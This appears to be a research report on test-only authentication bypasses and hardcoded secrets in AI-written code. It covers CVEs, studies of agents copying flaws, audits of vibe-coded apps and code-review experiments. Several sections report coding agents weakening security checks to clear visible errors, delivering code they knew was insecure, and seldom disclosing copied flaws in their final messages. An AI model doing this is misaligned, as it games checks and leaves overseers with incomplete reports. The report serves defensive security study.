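The mock was publicly known before it had its own CVE number. OSV's *CVE-2026-80104* (2026), a vulnerability record dated 25 August, describes a DB-GPT route for uploading "skills". The route used the uploaded file's name without checking it, so an attacker could write a file anywhere the server could. The attacker could add or replace a Python module this way and get the server to run it. The record lists `get_user_from_headers` as the route's only dependency. In a web framework, a dependency is a function that runs before the route and supplies something it needs, so this is close to the invoice service with a fake as its default.

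OSV's *CVE-2026-73034* (2026) describes a second upload flaw, which let an attacker choose the upload's destination by putting a path in the `user_id` header. HOL notes that the same mock also gave access to this route.

DB-GPT's maintainers fixed the uploads one at a time. In May 2026 they added a file name check, which went into version 0.8.1. They released version 0.8.2 on 26 August, one day after the first record described the always-admin function. It fixed the header flaw but dropped the file name check and still contained the mock. The advisory for the mock came eight weeks later.

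The project had other unauthenticated routes before this. GitLab's *CVE-2024-10835* (2025) describes an address in version 0.6.0 that ran any database query without access control. VulDB's *eosphoros-ai DB-GPT 0.7.5 Code Injection (CWE-94)* (2026) describes a flaw in version 0.7.5 that a user reported in February 2026. The function meant to check API keys returned early for every path that began with `/api/v1`, which let a stranger upload a package and run its code as root.

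This history is at least as consistent with an unfinished login as with a shortcut written to pass a test. The word "mock" describes what the function does but doesn't show why someone wrote it.

The advisory, HOL's article and the OSV records don't mention who wrote the mock function in DB-GPT's production code, so it is still unknown whether an AI did. DB-GPT contains an AI agent that attackers could misuse, but that isn't evidence that an AI wrote its login code. The Vibe Security Radar project tries to trace published vulnerabilities to AI-written commits using the names and dates in commit histories. But a commit under a person's name may still contain an agent's work.

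### Scope3's tests of a copy

Scope3's *Testing Gaps Analysis* is a post-mortem on an authentication bypass in the advertising-technology company's MCP server, a program that lets AI systems use its tools through the Model Context Protocol standard. The mistake was in the real server, while the mock used in the tests worked correctly.

When authentication failed, the server caught the error, logged a warning and carried on. This was for public tools, according to a comment in the code. The server then set a missing customer number to 1, replaced a missing API key with its own master key and used an empty list of permissions, which the program treated as full access. Anyone could therefore connect without logging in, read customer 1's data and use every tool.

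Scope3 had at least four files of authentication tests, covering areas such as the format of API keys, the reading of request headers, the lookup of customer numbers and the wording of errors. One file contained a class that imitated the real authentication function and always refused bad requests properly. The tests showed that the imitation worked, but no test started the real server, sent it a request without credentials and checked for status 401.

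The company says 95% of its tests checked small units of code, 5% checked parts working together over HTTP, and none checked the whole server. These round numbers are probably estimates. After the discovery, the team wrote 16 tests that send HTTP requests. Five check that the server refuses callers without valid credentials, and three check that it doesn't fall back to customer 1 or the master key. The new tests didn't run at first because the existing test setup loaded MSW, a tool that intercepts network requests and returns fake responses, so the team had to give them a separate configuration.

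A search for mocks in production code would probably find DB-GPT's function, but it would miss Scope3's flaw because the expression that supplied the customer number, `customerId || 1`, looks like an ordinary default. It resembles the fallback to `"dev-secret"`. It's unclear from Scope3's document whether a person or an agent wrote the server code, or whether anyone exploited the flaw.

### Cisco's development account

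Human programmers also ship development shortcuts by mistake. In July 2025, Cisco disclosed that some releases of Unified Communications Manager, its software for running company phone systems, contained a root account with a fixed password. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-20309* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Cisco had reserved these credentials for development. Customers could not change or delete them, and anyone who knew them could log in remotely with full control.

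Apostol (2025), in *Cisco Issues Patch for Critical Unified CM and SME Vulnerability (CVE-2025-20309)*, reports that the account was in versions 15.0.1.13010-1 through 15.0.1.13017-1, which were "Engineering Special" releases meant to deliver a limited set of fixes. An advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council says Cisco included the credentials by accident. CyberMaxx's *Critical Cisco Flaw CVE-2025-20309 Grants Remote Root Access* adds that Cisco found the problem in its own security testing and knew of no attacks.

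None of these accounts mentions an AI tool. The case also differs from the four commits in the invoice service, where the code that created the application was wrong. Here, the development account may be fine on an engineer's test machine, and the mistake is including it in a customer release. A review of the login code could miss this because the problem is in the package's contents.

### Whether later agents copy the flaw

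Once someone has merged a bypass, later agents will read it as part of the repository and may copy it. In a service with central authentication, any new route is open from the start even if they don't, just as several of DB-GPT's routes relied on one mock. Agents may also repeat an old flaw in new code, and researchers at ETH Zurich have tested whether they do.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which agents did identical tasks in repositories that differed only in the security of related code. In the first experiment, the agent had to write a new web application in a folder next to several finished ones, which it could read but didn't need. The 96 tasks were made from 24 applications in four programming frameworks. The researchers ran the tasks with secure versions of the neighbouring applications,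 with insecure versions, and with no neighbours. They then checked the new applications with functionality tests and real attacks, such as requests for files outside the permitted folder.

Insecure neighbours lowered the share of applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with having no neighbours. The drop was 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 and 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbours raised the share by 4.4 points on average, and by 9.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With three attempts per task, each model made 288 attempts in each condition, so a drop of 3.4 points means about ten fewer correct and secure applications per model. The effect is small, but it went in the same direction for all three models.

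The second experiment used real C and C++ projects, and the effect was much larger. The researchers started from known memory-safety flaws, mistakes that let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. They removed the code around each flaw and asked an agent to write it again from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project either had the necessary safety check or lacked it. The researchers then built the program and fed it an input known to trigger the original flaw.

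This gave 20 pairs of tasks from five projects, with five attempts at each task. All five models wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, writing secure code in 91% of its attempts in the safe repositories and 42% in the unsafe ones. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also copied flaws.

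The 35-point gap may overstate the harm done by bad code. The experiment had no neutral repository, because an agent can't complete part of a real project without reading the rest, so some of the gap may come from good examples helping the agent. Sun and colleagues also chose tasks where similar code existed elsewhere in the project, and many programming tasks won't have such a close model to copy. They used automatic filters to narrow 1,507 known flaws to 253 candidates, then reviewed about 50 of those by hand.

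Prompts changed the size of the effect but didn't remove it. When the researchers told agents to follow the repository's style, GLM 5.3's loss from insecure surrounding code doubled to 9.0 points. In the C and C++ projects, the same instruction widened the gap between safe and unsafe repositories for every model, to 55 points for Sol. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap for every model, as did a general reminder about security. With the reminder, Sol's code was secure in every attempt in the safe repositories but in only 68% of attempts in the unsafe ones. In the web applications, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure surrounding code, which suggests that agents relied less on existing code in general, not just on the insecure parts.

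When the researchers asked three models whether vulnerable C and C++ code they had each written contained any bugs, the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. In a separate copy of the conversation, the researchers asked why the model had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of cases it said it had followed code elsewhere in the project with a similar flaw. The first question somewhat encourages the model to look for a bug, and a model's explanation of its own work can be wrong, as with the "backward compatibility" excuse in the impossible tasks. But these explanations are consistent with the main result, in which changing only the surrounding code changed what the agents wrote.

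Unless asked, the models rarely mentioned the flaw. Opus 5.5 warned about it in the closing messages of 11.8% of its vulnerable attempts, and Opus 5 did so in 5.9%. Sol, Astra and GLM 5.3 never did. A user who reads only the closing message would usually not learn that the agent had repeated an old mistake.

This is better evidence for imitation than the earlier experiments on impossible tests, but it isn't evidence about login stubs. The web experiment covered seven CWE classes, including poor protection of credentials and incorrect authorization, but not missing authentication, hard-coded credentials or active debug code. Poor protection of credentials was among the three classes that agents copied most. Flaws had little effect on tasks where they didn't apply. If login stubs behave similarly, a leftover fake user would matter most when an agent writes another login or protects another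 route, and very little when the agent is formatting invoices.

Sun and colleagues warn of a cycle in which each copied flaw becomes an example for the next agent. Their web experiment gives this some support, because five neighbouring examples had a larger effect than one when the prompt told agents to follow the existing style. But they measured only one round of new code. In a real project, people and agents also repair flaws between rounds, and the experiments don't show whether copying would outpace those repairs.

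## How often do coding agents leave such bypasses behind?

No published study appears to count the test-only authentication bypasses that coding agents leave in production code. To count them, researchers would have to show that the code skips or fakes a login check, that real requests can reach it, that an agent wrote it, and that the agent did so to get past a test. Existing studies establish some of these facts but count broader categories, such as all login flaws or all hardcoded secrets, so their numbers put only rough limits on how often agents leave bypasses behind.

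### Login shortcuts on live websites

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) comes closest to a direct count of these bypasses. In vibe coding, a person describes an application in ordinary language and an agent writes nearly all of it. Many of these users have little programming experience, so nobody reviews the login code in many cases.

The researchers searched GitHub for traces of the coding tools Claude Code and Lovable. They found 74,800 repositories and removed trivial projects, tutorials and similar repositories. They kept only applications whose first commit carried an AI signature and whose AI-signed commits supplied at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, of which 984 were web applications with a working public site. They picked 200 of these 984 at random.

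Two coding agents, each working with two different sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 raw findings. The researchers merged duplicates and kept only the flaws that an AI-written commit had introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced whether an outsider's input could reach each flaw and tried a harmless probe on the live site. This cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then checked each remaining case against the source code and the site, and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable. These flaws are therefore on the production path, and the evidence that an agent wrote them is fairly strong, which is more than most other studies can offer.

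The researchers found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 applications. They sorted the flaws into the ten categories of a widely used list of web security risks published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation. Of the 1,186 flaws, 176 (14.8%) were "authentication failures", meaning missing or ineffective checks of identity or session, and these affected 51.5% of the applications. Another 339 were "broken access control", which includes missing authorization checks, and these affected 64%.

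About half of these applications therefore had some flaw in their login. The share with a bypass may be smaller, because the category covers weak checks as well as absent or fake ones. Deng and colleagues also give no separate figure for hardcoded credentials, which appear under several of their headings.

Their analysis of causes is more relevant to login bypasses. Two authors read the vulnerable code, its comments and its commit history, and assigned each flaw to one of eight causes, three of which match the ways a login bypass can arise. The last column comes from a later experiment in which an agent repeated some of the original tasks.

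| Cause | What happened | Flaws (share of 1,186) | Critical or high severity | Flaw returned when an agent repeated the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten obligation | The code marks a security step as temporary or unfinished, and nobody finishes it | 50 (4.2%) | 90% | 6 of 21 runs |
| Function-fix side effect | The agent clears a visible error by weakening a security check | 100 (8.4%) | 77% | 13 of 27 runs |
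| Demo-oriented design | The design itself uses a placeholder or a fixed demo key | 174 (14.7%) | 79% | 13 of 42 runs |

In one case of a forgotten obligation, a sign-in route looked up users by email address, with a comment to add password verification later and, for now, "just log them in". Anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user. In a case of a function-fix side effect, an application's login through Supabase, a hosted database and login service, returned an authentication error. The agent worked around the error by adding a separate login route with hardcoded credentials. These are among the clearest known cases of agents writing login bypasses that reached live sites.

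The three causes account for 324 flaws, but many of those aren't login bypasses. One demo-oriented application, for example, stored secret tokens in the browser with an encoding that anyone can reverse. Some bypasses may be among the 658 flaws that the researchers attribute to "hidden security rules", requirements that the user never stated. A validator that always returns true and has no code comment could easily be put in that category.

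The forgotten obligations give some idea of the lower end. The researchers say these flaws are concentrated in authentication and access control, where the temporary code takes the form of a bypass. A reasonable guess is that the 200 applications contained several dozen login or permission bypasses, though the study doesn't break down each cause by category. Someone could get close to the actual count by reading the 324 entries.

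Even then, the reader would have to guess which bypasses began with a test. The "visible error" behind a function-fix might be either a failed test or a message in the user's browser. The authors inferred the causes from what the agents left behind, and an agent's comments are weak evidence of its reasons.

The study probably missed few flaws. Two outside security researchers audited 20 of the repositories without seeing the results and found nothing new. The choice of applications is a more serious limit. All were open source and almost entirely AI-written, so the figures may not apply to a company whose programmers review each change. Claude Code also audited applications it had written, although the second auditor and the human checks reduce the risk of bias.

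### How often a repeated task goes wrong

A count of flaws in finished applications doesn't show how many opportunities the agents had to introduce them. Deng and colleagues partly addressed this by replaying 70 of the cases. They restored each project to its state before the flaw, asked an agent for the same feature, and checked whether the same flaw or a similar one appeared.

The standard set-up used GPT-5.6 Terra, a less capable version of Sol, and a short request like one a beginner might write. The flaw returned in 54 of 210 runs, or 25.7%. The rate was highest in the function-fix cases, at 48%. Sol's rate in those cases was 37%, but each model had only 27 runs (nine tasks, three runs each), so the difference is just three runs.

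The replay rates are almost certainly higher than the rates for ordinary work, because an earlier agent had gone wrong on every task in the set. They are more useful for showing how much the rate depends on the request. When the researchers added that the code should be ready for production, the overall rate fell to 11.0%. When they instead added detailed technical instructions, it rose to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the specification more literally and used less judgement. Neither version mentioned the flaw.

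Chance also affected the results, since three identical runs didn't all give the same result in 22% of the combinations of task and set-up. A team that tries an agent once on its login code and gets a proper check has learned rather little about what the agent will do next time.

Across all the set-ups, the flaw returned in 434 runs. In 90 of them, the agent acknowledged the risk while it worked but delivered the insecure code anyway, often adding a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem.

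### New login features in two test applications

DryRun Security, a code security company, watched agents add features one at a time. The company's report dates from March 2026, according to TechIntelPro's *DryRun Security research Claude generates most unresolved security flaws in AI-built apps* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes the experiment in more detail.

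The company gave three agents the same two projects: a web application for tracking children's allergies and family contacts, and a multiplayer racing game. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all older than the models in the replay experiment. The prompts contained realistic product specifications and no security advice. Each agent submitted its work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a team can review before merging.

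DryRun's scanner found at least one vulnerability in 26 of the 30 pull requests (87%). Its 38 scans of pull requests and whole codebases reported 143 issues, but that total overstates how many remained at the end. The final scans of the six finished codebases found 53 issues, so the 143 must include flaws that the agents later fixed or that more than one scan reported. The web project also had nine issues before the agents began.

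Three of the findings come close to the bypasses in the invoice service:

- **Hardcoded fallback secrets.** All three versions of the game had a fixed JWT signing secret in the code as a fallback, like `"dev-secret"` in the invoice service.
- **A temporary token bypass.** This flaw was still in the final version of Codex's web application.
- **A way to bypass the protection on disabling two-factor authentication.** Two-factor authentication (2FA) asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Only Claude's web application had this flaw.

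The fallback secrets are the closest match to a test-only bypass. The other two findings aren't clear evidence of a shortcut written for a test, because Help Net Security doesn't describe the code. A "temporary token" could be a fixed token that the agent meant to remove, but many login systems also issue a short-lived token between the password and the second factor, and the flaw may be that the service accepts this token for more than the second-factor step.

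In the game, all three agents wrote a correct login check for ordinary web requests but did not apply it to WebSocket connections, which stay open so that players can exchange data continuously. No stub was involved, but the result for an attacker was much the same. A study that searches only for fake users and hardcoded tokens would miss this flaw, while one that counts every flaw that lets strangers in would overstate the number of test shortcuts.

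DryRun has a commercial interest in these results because, according to Sacra's *DryRun Security*, it sells the two services it used in the experiment, pull-request review and scans of whole repositories. DryRun used its own tool to decide what counted as an issue, and Help Net Security mentions no outside check of the findings. It also didn't have human programmers build the same applications for comparison. The experiment is decent evidence that agents can write weak login code without being prompted to, but two applications are too few to give a general rate.

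### Hardcoded secrets in pull requests

*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) is a much larger study that uses real projects, but it leaves out most login code. It covers 4,022 pull requests from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by coding agents such as Copilot, Claude Code, Devin and Codex. The researchers searched 16,112 file changes for security smells, which are patterns that suggest a risk.

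Two language models labelled the changes, and the researchers combined the models' findings. On a sample of 376 changes that people had also labelled, about 91% of the items the models flagged were correct, and the models found about 78% of what the people had found. Overall, 38.9% of the pull requests had at least one smell. We can infer almost nothing about logins from this figure, because 82.3% of the smells concerned the software supply chain (for example, installing a package without fixing its version).

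The models flagged 294 hardcoded secrets, the category relevant here, and 272 of those labels were correct. Sakib and colleagues judged 74 of the 272 to be genuine, live credentials. Agents had introduced 24 of them (32.4%) and human collaborators the other 50 (67.6%). That is about one agent-written live secret for every 170 pull requests in the study.

This figure is probably too low for login bypasses. The researchers looked only at files they considered high-risk, which were CI settings, infrastructure configuration, secrets files and shell scripts, so they would have missed a fake administrator in `auth.py`. They also kept only the lines that each change added, so they would not have seen an agent delete a login check.

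The test for genuine secrets could also miss some bypasses. A string such as `"test-admin-token"` works as a password if the service accepts it, even though it looks like a dummy value and isn't a live credential for any outside system. Some of the 198 secrets that the researchers set aside may have been strings like this, but confirming that would require checking what each program does with them.

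The human share is unsurprising because people have real passwords to paste into a file, while an agent in a sandbox may have none. An agent without a real credential is more likely to invent one, which is harmless in most files but dangerous in a login check.

### Bypasses that agents fail to remove

The number of bypasses in production depends on how many bypasses agents add and how many they remove. In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents remove vulnerabilities. They used AI agents to build 353 small software projects, each with at least three planted vulnerabilities, and asked other agents to find and repair the vulnerabilities. The tasks covered 151 CWE types. An attempt succeeded only if the repaired program kept all its tested functions and blocked every attack in a hidden set of tests.

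GLM-5.3 had the best result, 28.33%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 26.06%. These rates are low partly because an agent that repairs only two of three flaws fails. Average scores, which give credit for partial repairs, rose from 44.5 out of 100 before the repairs to between 51 and 76 afterwards, depending on the model and its software. The tests can also be too lenient, as experts who reviewed 100 passing patches judged eight incomplete.

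In one failed repair, the bypass closely resembled a test-mode flag. A service was supposed to give files from a restricted vault only to registered callers, but a helper function exempted any caller whose name began with `public-`. Sol strengthened the code that keeps requests inside the permitted folder but left the exemption in place. An unregistered caller named `public-guest` could still read a vault file, whereas the reference solution returned status 403 for the same request.

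The agents that built the project, not Sol, planted that exception, so the case is no evidence of how often Sol writes bypasses. But it shows that a capable agent told to look for vulnerabilities can work on a service's security and leave a bypass in place. An agent adding an ordinary feature has less reason to look for one.

In another attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 was repairing a service that should accept each nonce, a one-time value, only once. The model added a test that sent the same request twice, and the service refused the second one, but only because that request's version number was out of date. When Luo and colleagues sent a used nonce with the current version number, the service accepted it. Agents that test their own login repairs could make the same mistake if the request they expect to be refused is invalid for two reasons.

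The planted flaws also didn't include simple stubs, because the instructions for building the projects required complete programs without them. An agent would not have met a `get_current_user` that just returns an administrator, which might be easier to spot than the `public-` exception. We therefore can't use the repair rates to estimate what share of authentication stubs a later agent would remove.

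### Published vulnerabilities with an AI signature

Another approach is to start with published vulnerabilities and trace who or what wrote the code, as Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* does. According to AppSec Labs' *AI wrote the code the CVE is still yours*, the project traces each vulnerability to its original commit using git blame, a command that shows which commit last changed each line of a file. It then looks for more than 15 signatures of AI tools, including bots' email addresses, typical commit messages and co-author lines.

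The dashboard lists 78 AI-linked CVEs from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, of which 43 have critical or high severity. They make up 0.17% of the 46,831 advisories the researchers scanned, but this is not the share of vulnerabilities that AI wrote. When the count was 74, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, called it a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, because the other cases could also have involved AI that the project was unable to detect.

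Zhao cited OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that appears to be heavily vibe-coded. It had more than 300 advisories, but someone had removed most traces of AI, so the project could confirm AI involvement in only about 20. From cases like this, he estimated that the real total was 5 to 10 times the count, which would mean roughly 370 to 740 vulnerabilities. This is an informed guess that depends on how typical OpenClaw is.

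Commit signatures also distort the count. A tool that signs its commits by default will look worse than one that leaves no signature. Of the ten most recent vulnerabilities on the dashboard, eight are attributed to Claude Code and two to Devin, which may reflect which tools sign their commits as much as how secure their code is. A signature also covers a whole commit, so a person may have written the vulnerable line. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, and without one it is much harder to know which lines to trace.

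Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six cases in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Wider use of agents could explain the rise, but so could a burst of advisories from one project, since five of the ten most recent entries concern OpenClaw.

Three of those ten involve a failure to control who gets in. In MyTube, a visitor without an account could become an administrator by registering a passkey, a type of login credential. One OpenClaw plugin accepted a caller whose display name matched an entry on the list of permitted users, and another let in anyone with access to the chat service if the list was empty. The second OpenClaw flaw resembles the one in Scope3's server, which treated an empty list of permissions as full access. None of the three descriptions mentions a test or a mock.

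The project doesn't cover most of the relevant software, because CVEs are mainly for products that other people install. A company that finds a fake administrator in its own invoice service will usually fix it without publishing a CVE. Even a published case such as DB-GPT's mock user function would count only if its commit carried an AI signature.

### Comparisons with human-written code

A rate for coding agents would be more informative alongside a rate for human developers. There seems to be no human baseline for test-only bypasses, but there are some for broader categories.

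The closest figures on such bypasses are in Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, which compares pull requests written with and without AI. Improper password handling, which included hardcoded credentials, improvised authentication logic and unsafe password storage, was nearly twice as frequent in the AI pull requests. Security issues overall were about 1.5 times as frequent.

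*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, found a bigger gap. Vibe-coded commits introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of human-only commits, and 3.2 times the rate of commits that people and agents wrote together. The study counted vulnerabilities with Semgrep, which searches source code for known patterns. Semgrep will find some hardcoded secrets, but it may well miss a function that returns an ordinary-looking user. People who let an agent write everything may also choose different projects or care less about security, so the agent may not explain the whole gap.

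Authentication failures appeared in 51.5% of the vibe-coded sample, against 2.92% of applications in OWASP's data. Deng and colleagues print the two figures side by side but warn against comparing them directly, because the applications and the detection methods were so different. An audit by four AI reviewers that probes the live site should find far more than a routine scan.

In the AIDev result, people introduced about two-thirds of the live secrets, which is the opposite of the pattern in the other comparisons. The result counts leaked credentials in agent-assisted work and has no group of projects without agents, so it doesn't contradict those comparisons. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same login tasks, with the same unreachable login server, and count the bypasses in the code each group considered finished.

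The table lists the figure from each source that comes nearest to a count of test-only bypasses.

| Source | Unit counted | Nearest category | Number | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, audit | Exploitable flaws in 200 live applications | Authentication failures | 176 flaws, affecting 51.5% of applications | Mixes bypasses with other login flaws |
| Deng and colleagues, replay | Repeated runs of nine past tasks | Security checks weakened to clear an error | 13 of 27 runs | An earlier agent had failed every task |
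| DryRun's experiment, in Help Net Security | Security issues in two applications, each built by three agents | Hardcoded fallback JWT secrets | All three versions of the game | DryRun sells the scanner that found them |
| Sakib and colleagues | Live secrets in 4,022 pull requests | Secrets that agents introduced | 24 of 74 | Leaves out ordinary login code |
| Luo and colleagues | Attempts to repair planted flaws | Complete repairs of any flaw type | 28.33% for the best agent | Measures repair, and excludes plain stubs |
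| Georgia Tech SSLab | Published CVEs | CVEs with an AI signature | 78 by 24 March 2026 | Misses AI code without a signature |
| Help Net Security, on pull requests | Findings in AI and human pull requests | Improper password handling | Nearly twice as frequent with AI | Includes unsafe password storage |
| *SWE-chat* | Scanner findings in commits | Vulnerabilities of any type | 3.8 times the human-only rate | The scanner may overlook stubs |

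## Why do reviewers miss the bypass in a diff?

A reviewer normally reads a change as a diff, which shows the added and removed lines with a few unchanged lines around them. That is enough to spot a mistake in the new lines, but whether a service authenticates its callers often depends on code and settings that the change doesn't touch.

### An invoice export, as the reviewer sees it

Suppose the company's accountants want to download all the invoices as a spreadsheet. An agent builds this as a small separate application, so that large downloads don't slow down the invoice service. The main service's middleware doesn't protect the new application, so its functions have to check callers themselves. The reviewer sees this diff:

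```diff
  exports.py (new file)
+ from accounts import current_user
+ from settings import EXPORT_LOGIN
+
+ def create_export(request):
+     if EXPORT_LOGIN:
+         user = current_user(request)
+         if user.role != "admin":
+             raise Forbidden()
+     return Response(database.save_export())
+
+ def download_export(request, export_id):
+     return Response(database.load_export(export_id))

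  test_exports.py (new file)
+ def test_admin_can_export():
+     response = client.post("/exports", headers=ADMIN_TOKEN)
+     assert response.status_code == 200
```

The code is tidy and a green tick below the diff shows that all 21 tests passed, so a busy reviewer could approve the change in a minute.

`current_user` is defined in `accounts.py`, which this commit doesn't change, so the diff shows only the function's name. If an agent replaced the function's body months ago with a line that returns an administrator, the new diff looks the same as it would with a real login check. DB-GPT's upload route had the same problem. It relied on `get_user_from_headers`, whose name doesn't suggest that every caller becomes an administrator.

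The diff also doesn't show the value of `EXPORT_LOGIN`, so the reviewer can't tell whether production requires a login. `settings.py` reads the value from the production server's configuration, which this company keeps in another repository. If the default is off and nobody has set `EXPORT_LOGIN` in that configuration, the application skips the login.

`download_export` never calls `current_user`, so anyone who guesses an export's number can download the file. No line in the function is wrong, so the reviewer has to notice that one is missing. That is fairly easy here because the function above has a check, but much harder in a change of several hundred lines.

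A reviewer may also take the passing tests as proof that the login works, although the new test sends an administrator's token and no test sends a request without one.

A bypass is much easier to see when a commit replaces a signature check with `return True`, because the diff shows the deleted check beside the new line. Most reviewers would probably object. To find the problems in the export, a reviewer would have to open `accounts.py`, look up the production setting and check who may call each function, which takes far longer than reading the diff.

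### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers have measured what reviewers notice by planting flaws in a change and asking people to review it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 participants, most of them software developers, about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. They didn't say at first that the study was about security.

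Whether participants found the flaw depended partly on which one they received. In one version, the code put the user's text directly into a database query, which lets an attacker rewrite the query (SQL injection). In the other, the code accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. Both flaws come from a missing check on input, and participants could find either one from the changed lines alone. Of the 80 participants who received the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) who received the missing range check.

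Textbooks teach what SQL injection looks like, and several participants called it common and easy to spot. The missing call in `download_export` is more like a missing range check, which has no recognisable appearance, so the reviewer has to work out what should be there.

Braz and colleagues then told the participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and let those who had missed it look again. After the warning, 13 of the remaining 28 found the SQL injection, but only 7 of the remaining 52 found the missing range check. In total, 60 of the 146 participants never found the flaw. Some mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

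A follow-up experiment, *Less is More* (2022), is more like reviewing a change that has passed its automated checks, because the researchers told all 150 participants to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. The change was 160 lines of Java for registering users. It wrote a user's password to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm. Some participants were simply asked to review the code, and others were told that the researchers were interested in security problems.

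| Experiment | Planted flaw | Found without a security prompt | Found with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues | SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Braz and colleagues | Missing range check | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| *Less is More* | Password in an error log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| *Less is More* | Outdated MD5 algorithm | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

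In the first experiment, the last column counts the same people after a second look. In the second, it describes a separate group.

Asking reviewers to look for security problems takes little effort and is fairly effective, but about half the reviewers who were asked still missed each flaw in *Less is More*. Another 76 participants received a security checklist along with the request. The checklist did not produce a statistically significant improvement, even when every item was relevant to the code.

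The participants' explanations help explain how a login bypass gets through review. Some focused on the code's structure and readability. One assumed that somebody else would do a separate security assessment. Another, who missed the MD5 problem, said, "I was expecting that this could be configured in another part of the software." A reviewer who makes that assumption about `EXPORT_LOGIN` will approve the export without looking up the setting.

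Neither experiment included a fake login, so the detection rate for authentication stubs could be higher or lower than these figures. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code on a website, while a colleague who knows the repository might remember that `current_user` is a stub. But the experiments put all the evidence on the screen, which a real diff may not do.

### Defects that passed review in Chromium OS

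Evidence from a real project also suggests that reviewers are bad at spotting problems with access. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied Chromium OS, an open-source operating system where every change must be reviewed. Among 404,878 review requests between 2011 and 2019, they found 516 reviews that caught a security defect. They also traced defects in the project's bug tracker back to 374 reviews that had approved the faulty code.

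The two groups contained very different kinds of defect:

| Kind of defect | Reviews that caught one | Reviews that missed one |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Improper synchronization | 109 | 13 |
| Improper access control | 8 | 58 |
| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Insufficient verification of data authenticity | 0 | 13 |

Improper access control includes failures of authentication and authorization. The last row covers programs that accept data without properly checking that it is genuine, such as a token validator that always returns true.

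Paul and colleagues found the caught defects by searching review comments for 105 security words, and the missed ones in the bug tracker. The relative size of the two groups therefore depends partly on the method, and these numbers don't show that reviewers miss 88% of access-control defects. The comparison between kinds of defect is more reliable, but the search may have missed some kinds more often than others. For example, a reviewer who wrote "Who is allowed to call this?" would have raised an access-control problem without using any of the 105 words.

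Still, the pattern is plausible, because a reviewer can recognise a dangerous function from its name on a single line but needs to know what the surrounding program does to judge an access check. Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers were more likely to miss defects that require this wider knowledge of the program.

Reviewers were also less likely to catch a defect when the change touched more directories. Surprisingly, reviewers who had done more reviews missed more defects. The study doesn't establish why, but they may also have had more reviews waiting and so spent less time on each.

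### More changes for each reviewer

Coding agents increase the number of changes that need review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

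The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of pull requests with a comment written by a person also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without any comment stayed at about half. A reviewer may read carefully and still approve without commenting, so these figures don't show how closely people looked. But a reviewer with twice the work is less likely to open `accounts.py` to check a function that the diff only mentions.

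He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those with the AI label were about as likely to get a human review as the others. They also got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. The loss of human review seems to have affected the company's work generally rather than AI-written changes in particular.

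The company's rough measures of quality stayed steady. Developers didn't revert a larger share of changes, and they weren't unusually likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues count this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that such measures can miss defects. They would be especially likely to miss an authentication stub, because it causes genuine users no trouble. The study also covers just one company, which didn't limit spending on AI tools.

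Other studies agree about the workload but are less consistent about how people treat agents' code. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares pull requests in AI developers' public repositories. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of those without signs of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it.

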